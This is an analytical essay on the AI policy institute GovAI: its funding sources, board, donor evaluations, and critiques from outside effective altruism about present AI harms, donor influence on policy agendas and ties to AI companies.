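GovAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, totalling about $13.0 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another $2.8 million, which Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The grants dated February and June 2025 total $6.2 million, just over half of what GovAI spent that year, although some of the money may have been for later years.

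GovAI also thanks Longview Philanthropy, which received nearly $16 million from Open Philanthropy in October 2024, so the two are not wholly separate sources of money. GovAI has acknowledged that it relies on a few donors, and said it would hire a fundraiser to find more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, supported GovAI on stricter terms. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $756,000 for GovAI, of which $696,000 is a matching pledge. Tallinn would pay 25 cents for every dollar that GovAI raised elsewhere by the end of September 2026, so GovAI had to raise about $2.8 million to receive the full pledge.

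Since GovAI left its fiscal sponsor in 2024, its board has had formal authority over the institute. Dafoe, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, left the earlier advisory board at that point, which removed two obvious conflicts of interest. By November 2026 the board had four members: the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McCauley and Toner both sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, was on the board at the end of 2025 but is no longer listed.

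GovAI still has some ties with its funders. Longview's AI programme director is a GovAI affiliate, and both Longview and Coefficient Giving have proposed projects for GovAI's applied fellows. A fellow could therefore spend part of the placement working for one of GovAI's donors.

### What donors think of it

Donors have said little in public about how much good their money does at GovAI. On its page for donors, *Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, Giving What We Can says it has no information on GovAI's cost-effectiveness beyond the fact that GovAI works on an important problem in a reasonably promising way. Giving What We Can does not evaluate individual charities itself, so a listing there is a weak endorsement. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can.

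Open Philanthropy's public explanations are also brief. It said that a committee set the amount of its 2020 grant, $450,000, by pooling members' judgements, and it referred readers to earlier write-ups for the pros and cons. When it gave $400,000 in November 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) described GovAI's work in one sentence and did not assess the results. The repeated and growing grants suggest that a well-informed funder was satisfied, but they don't show what persuaded it or whether it tried to estimate what would have happened without GovAI.

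The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much each group of its evaluators recommended. Each evaluator estimates how useful additional money would be to each applicant. In 2025 the six evaluators in the main group recommended nothing for GovAI. The three in the "freedom" group, who included Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also reviews AI charities, recommended $7,000. The "fairness" group recommended $318,000, its largest listed sum for any applicant. A calculation that averaged all the evaluators' estimates added $431,000.

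The main group's members were judging the value of extra money, and GovAI already had a large donor, so their zero does not mean that they thought its work was worthless. But they do not seem to have considered GovAI an urgent case. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a simulated $15 million budget increase gave GovAI only $290,000 more, compared with $1.2 million for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

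Two of the evaluators had links to GovAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh was in the main group, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom GovAI now lists as an affiliate, was in the fairness group. The announcement does not say whether either stood aside when their group considered GovAI.

People in effective altruism also disagree more widely about whether donors have funded too much AI governance research and too little advocacy. Critics of the current balance argue that governments have plenty of proposals but lack the political pressure to adopt them. Defenders of research reply that campaigners need sound proposals, and that officials listen more readily to an institute that does not campaign. The 2025 round supports the critics somewhat, since the evaluators recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, about twice what they recommended for GovAI. But they also recommended $1.0 million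 for a research centre at RAND, so they were not turning away from research in general.

GovAI does not fall clearly on either side of this dispute. Its researchers brief officials themselves, and its fellows can go on to join campaigns, think tanks or governments. Its accounts do not separate the cost of research from the cost of training, so a donor who values only one cannot tell how much of it a grant would fund.

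## Criticism from outside effective altruism

The dispute over research and advocacy is mostly between people who already agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics outside effective altruism question whether that risk should be a priority, or object to who funds the work on it. Their three main charges are that the focus on catastrophic risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, that a few donors can buy influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and that close ties to AI companies serve those companies' interests. Most of these critics write about Open Philanthropy, the British government's AI taskforce or effective altruism in general, and hardly any mention GovAI, so a charge that is true of the wider network may not be true of GovAI.

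### Catastrophic risk and present harms

The journal *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" distracts from the risks AI poses today and should stop. The editorial said that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to develop AI and investors to fund it, and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate about regulation.

AlgorithmWatch (2025), a European nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems, makes a more detailed case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention but object to how longtermists rank them. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. A longtermist might multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who would otherwise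 live. If that number is ten trillion, reducing the risk by one in a million is worth ten million lives on average, more than almost any present-day reform could save.

Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probabilities come from polling experts about something that has never happened, so the calculation only looks precise. Their example is a 2017 survey of AI researchers that Dafoe co-wrote, which is the closest they come to mentioning GovAI. They also think the method favours risks with short causal chains that are easy to model. For instance, they say longtermists give much less attention to the possibility that human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which might then fail to deal with a threat to human survival.

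GovAI's work on biological weapons is open to the objection about false precision, but it does not depend on longtermism. In a 2025 report for GovAI, Luca Righetti considered a scenario in which AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which Righetti equated to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five expert forecasters reviewed the report and gave similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain. A reader who gives no weight to distant generations could still want to prevent those deaths.

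The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of two Cambridge centres that study such risks, replied to *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He thought *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had strong enough grounds to dismiss the danger.

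An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replied that this doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people have claimed are far from tiny. This is a good argument that somebody should work on catastrophic risk, but it is less helpful for deciding how to divide a limited budget, which is much of what the critics care about. Price thinks the same community should study both kinds of risk.

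Whether the displacement has happened is an empirical question. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the charge into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each claim, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts from present harms.

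They found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, for example, but ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation. California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They did accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may be a priority for people worried about present harms but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

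Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Part of the evidence is also out of date, because California passed a law on frontier models the year after the veto. A critic could also say that attention to present harms would have grown faster without the competition. Nobody can observe that alternative, so it is as hard for critics to prove that GovAI's influence was bad as it is for supporters to prove that it was good.

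Other evidence suggests that present harms remain firmly on the policy agenda. Campos and Schiff observe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include large sections on ethics. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) credit scholars of present harms in *The Stories We Govern By* with informing the EU's AI Act. In 2026, security incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) made severe risks less speculative, and lawsuits over harm to chatbot users showed that present harms persist.

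### GovAI's publications in 2025

GovAI's own priorities are easier to check. Its report for 2025 lists 28 publications, which the table sorts into categories by title. Each publication counts once, in the first category that fits. A survey on risk thresholds counts as company practice because GovAI groups it with that work.

| Subject | Publications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | 3 | Forecasts of biological risk from language models |
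| Company practice | 4 | Outside reviews of safety frameworks |
| Labour and economics | 2 | How exposed companies' workforces are to language models |
| Agents | 7 | Labelling the activity of AI agents |
| Other | 12 | Britain's approach to regulation |

GovAI also lists eight shorter pieces. Three are about jobs or sharing the wealth from AI, one is about agents, and none is about catastrophic misuse.

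A quarter of the 28 publications are about misuse or company practice, so GovAI does not work only on catastrophes. One of the economic papers found that language models could directly affect 17% of the tasks done by an average American company's workforce, or 47% if companies partly built them into other software. In the papers on agents, GovAI's researchers call for ways to trace an agent's actions to a particular user, so that somebody is accountable if it breaks the law. This would be useful whether or not agents ever threaten humanity.

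But none of the 28 titles mentions discrimination, privacy or harm to chatbot users. AlgorithmWatch could fairly complain that GovAI leaves those subjects to others. This specialisation displaces other work only if it takes money or attention that the other work would have received, and a count of publications cannot show whether it does. The count also gives every paper equal weight, although GovAI's best-documented influence is on rules for frontier models, where severe risks matter most.

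### Donors and agenda-setting

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three top Senate lieutenants on AI each had such a fellow. Another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies sooner. Lazzaro's account of Politico's investigation does not mention GovAI.

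Lazzaro called this influence covert, but Open Philanthropy had advertised the programme on its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page, which invited applications for placements in Congress, executive offices and think tanks. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) puts the cost of one cohort at $2.87 million. A 1970 federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Even so, people who deal with a senator's office may not know who pays the adviser they are talking to.

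Müller and Spielkamp describe one placement in detail. Max Katz joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office through the fellowship in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Müller and Spielkamp call this a direct channel of influence. The placement is good evidence of access, but they do not show what Katz advised or what Heinrich would have done without him. GovAI's secondments to the British government raise a similar concern.

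Matsakis (2023) noted in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Politico had also investigated the influence of effective altruists in Britain. Matsakis found several new groups in Washington, most of them linked to effective altruism, but did not mention GovAI. Open Philanthropy was the largest source of money for this cause. It had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, and some of its money supported one of the new groups through another think tank. Another group's co-founder was paying for it personally, and a third had anonymous donors from technology and finance.

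The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the Horizon Institute, another organisation that places fellows, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The article also notes that national security hawks share effective altruists' support for controls on chip exports. These allies reached their view for their own reasons, so officials would have heard the case for those controls without any fellows.

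Donors can also influence a debate by deciding which groups can afford to join it. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) describes European civil society groups working on AI as few and financially precarious. The fund pooled money from 14 foundations to support 30 organisations. These organisations named 41 philanthropic funders between them, and two-thirds of the organisations also received money from at least one of the fund's partner foundations. Many said they would have to reduce or stop their work on AI without further grants.

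The fund's staff wrote that a "flood of Silicon Valley money" into effective altruism had helped drive the discussion of existential risk. Their example was the Future of Life Institute, which got most of its money from Elon Musk's foundation, and they did not name GovAI. They worried that policymakers would mistake the institute's call for a pause in AI development for the view of civil society as a whole.

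The fund raises money for the groups it describes, so it has an interest in showing that they need more. Its own research also suggests other reasons for the shortage. The war in Ukraine, the climate emergency and inflation had squeezed foundations' budgets, and some foundation staff thought AI was too complicated for them. The review contains no evidence that the technology donors would otherwise have supported rights groups. Their money probably made one side of the debate more prominent without taking much funding from the other.

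In Europe, the news service MLex raised the issue in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* GovAI's influence is easier to trace there because Anderljung helped draft the Code of Practice. But the AI Act had imposed duties concerning systemic risk before the drafting began, so the drafters did not introduce the subject.

Some opponents of regulation also object to the donors. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Open Philanthropy of spending "propaganda money" to frighten the public. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the gap is very weak evidence about the effect of donations. Fortune quoted Open Philanthropy's reply that it supports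 "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits. That doesn't answer the charge, because nonpartisan work can still change what policymakers discuss.

The charge about donors has the best evidence of the three. Campos and Schiff are fairly sympathetic to the field, and Schiff co-wrote a GovAI report on public opinion in 2025, but they write that it is "difficult to overstate" how important Open Philanthropy's funding is to the field. They warn that relying on a few wealthy donors exposes a movement to those donors' troubles, as the scandal around the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried showed. The main text of their chapter discusses the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began, but does not name GovAI. GovAI has the same weakness, however, because it also relies on a few large funders.

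A donor can have this kind of power without dictating anyone's conclusions. When officials needed advice on frontier AI in 2023, they could only consult experts whom somebody had already paid to study it. Companies could also pay to lobby them, and had much more money. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro, almost six times GovAI's total spending in 2025.

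### Ties to AI companies

Müller and Spielkamp argue that existential risk is a convenient subject for AI companies because it never threatens their profits, which continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if humanity goes extinct. Meanwhile, the companies can point to their safety research as evidence of responsibility. This argument is weaker against the rules GovAI has promoted than against abstract talk of extinction, since testing and reporting cost companies money whether or not a catastrophe happens.

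The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more ideological critique. They see effective altruism and longtermism as part of a bundle of related ideologies they call TESCREAL. The other letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism and rationalism, as Brown Political Review's *High Tech, High Minded* explains. The history supports part of this critique. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to study extinction risk from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor. GovAI is also connected to that history through Bostrom's institute.

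But a proposal's origins do not show whether it would work, and people with this background disagree widely about policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose a text by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to represent people worried about existential risk. The text calls for a worldwide halt to AI development or strict regulation of it, which is far from GovAI's proposals for reporting and testing.

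Campos and Schiff raise a more practical concern about the companies, warning that funders may hesitate to support anything too hostile to the industry. They compare the field to one in which environmental activists and oil executives are close friends. Elsewhere in the chapter, they use Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI to show how hard it is to agree on a grant's effect. Critics said the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety.

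GovAI's ties to companies include co-authors, former colleagues and private advice on safety frameworks, but its published work does not appear to favour them. In 2025 its researchers proposed that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks, and co-wrote a paper arguing that companies' in-house evaluations are not enough. Outsiders cannot tell whether GovAI is equally firm in private, and it has a reason to be gentle if it wants companies to keep seeking its advice.

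The sharpest dispute over company ties concerned Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which helped set the agenda for the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, investigated four people connected with the taskforce but did not name GovAI.

- Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy, and living with its executive director, when it made the grant to OpenAI.
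- Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind.
- Yoshua Bengio led a research institute in Montreal to which Google had committed $10 million since 2016.
- David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

The Citizens concluded that big technology companies and effective altruism together explained why the agenda included distant dangers but not immediate harms. Byline Times published a version of the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which reported that the government department responsible did not respond to requests for comment.

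These connections were a good reason to ask for fuller disclosure, but they do not show that the companies got what they wanted. Earlier that year Bengio had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and such a pause would have held back Google as well as its rivals. The link to GovAI is indirect, in that the taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which has close ties to GovAI.

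Opinions of the summit improved once it was over. Before the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that it had been criticised for a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus". Afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, he credited the prime minister with some successes, including the attendance of senior American and European politicians. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, reported that the companies would give governments early access to their models but had offered few details.

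AI companies had their own access to Rishi Sunak when he was prime minister, so he would have heard about the danger from AI even if GovAI had never existed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and spoke to Keir Starmer's cabinet the following year, according to the New Statesman (2026).
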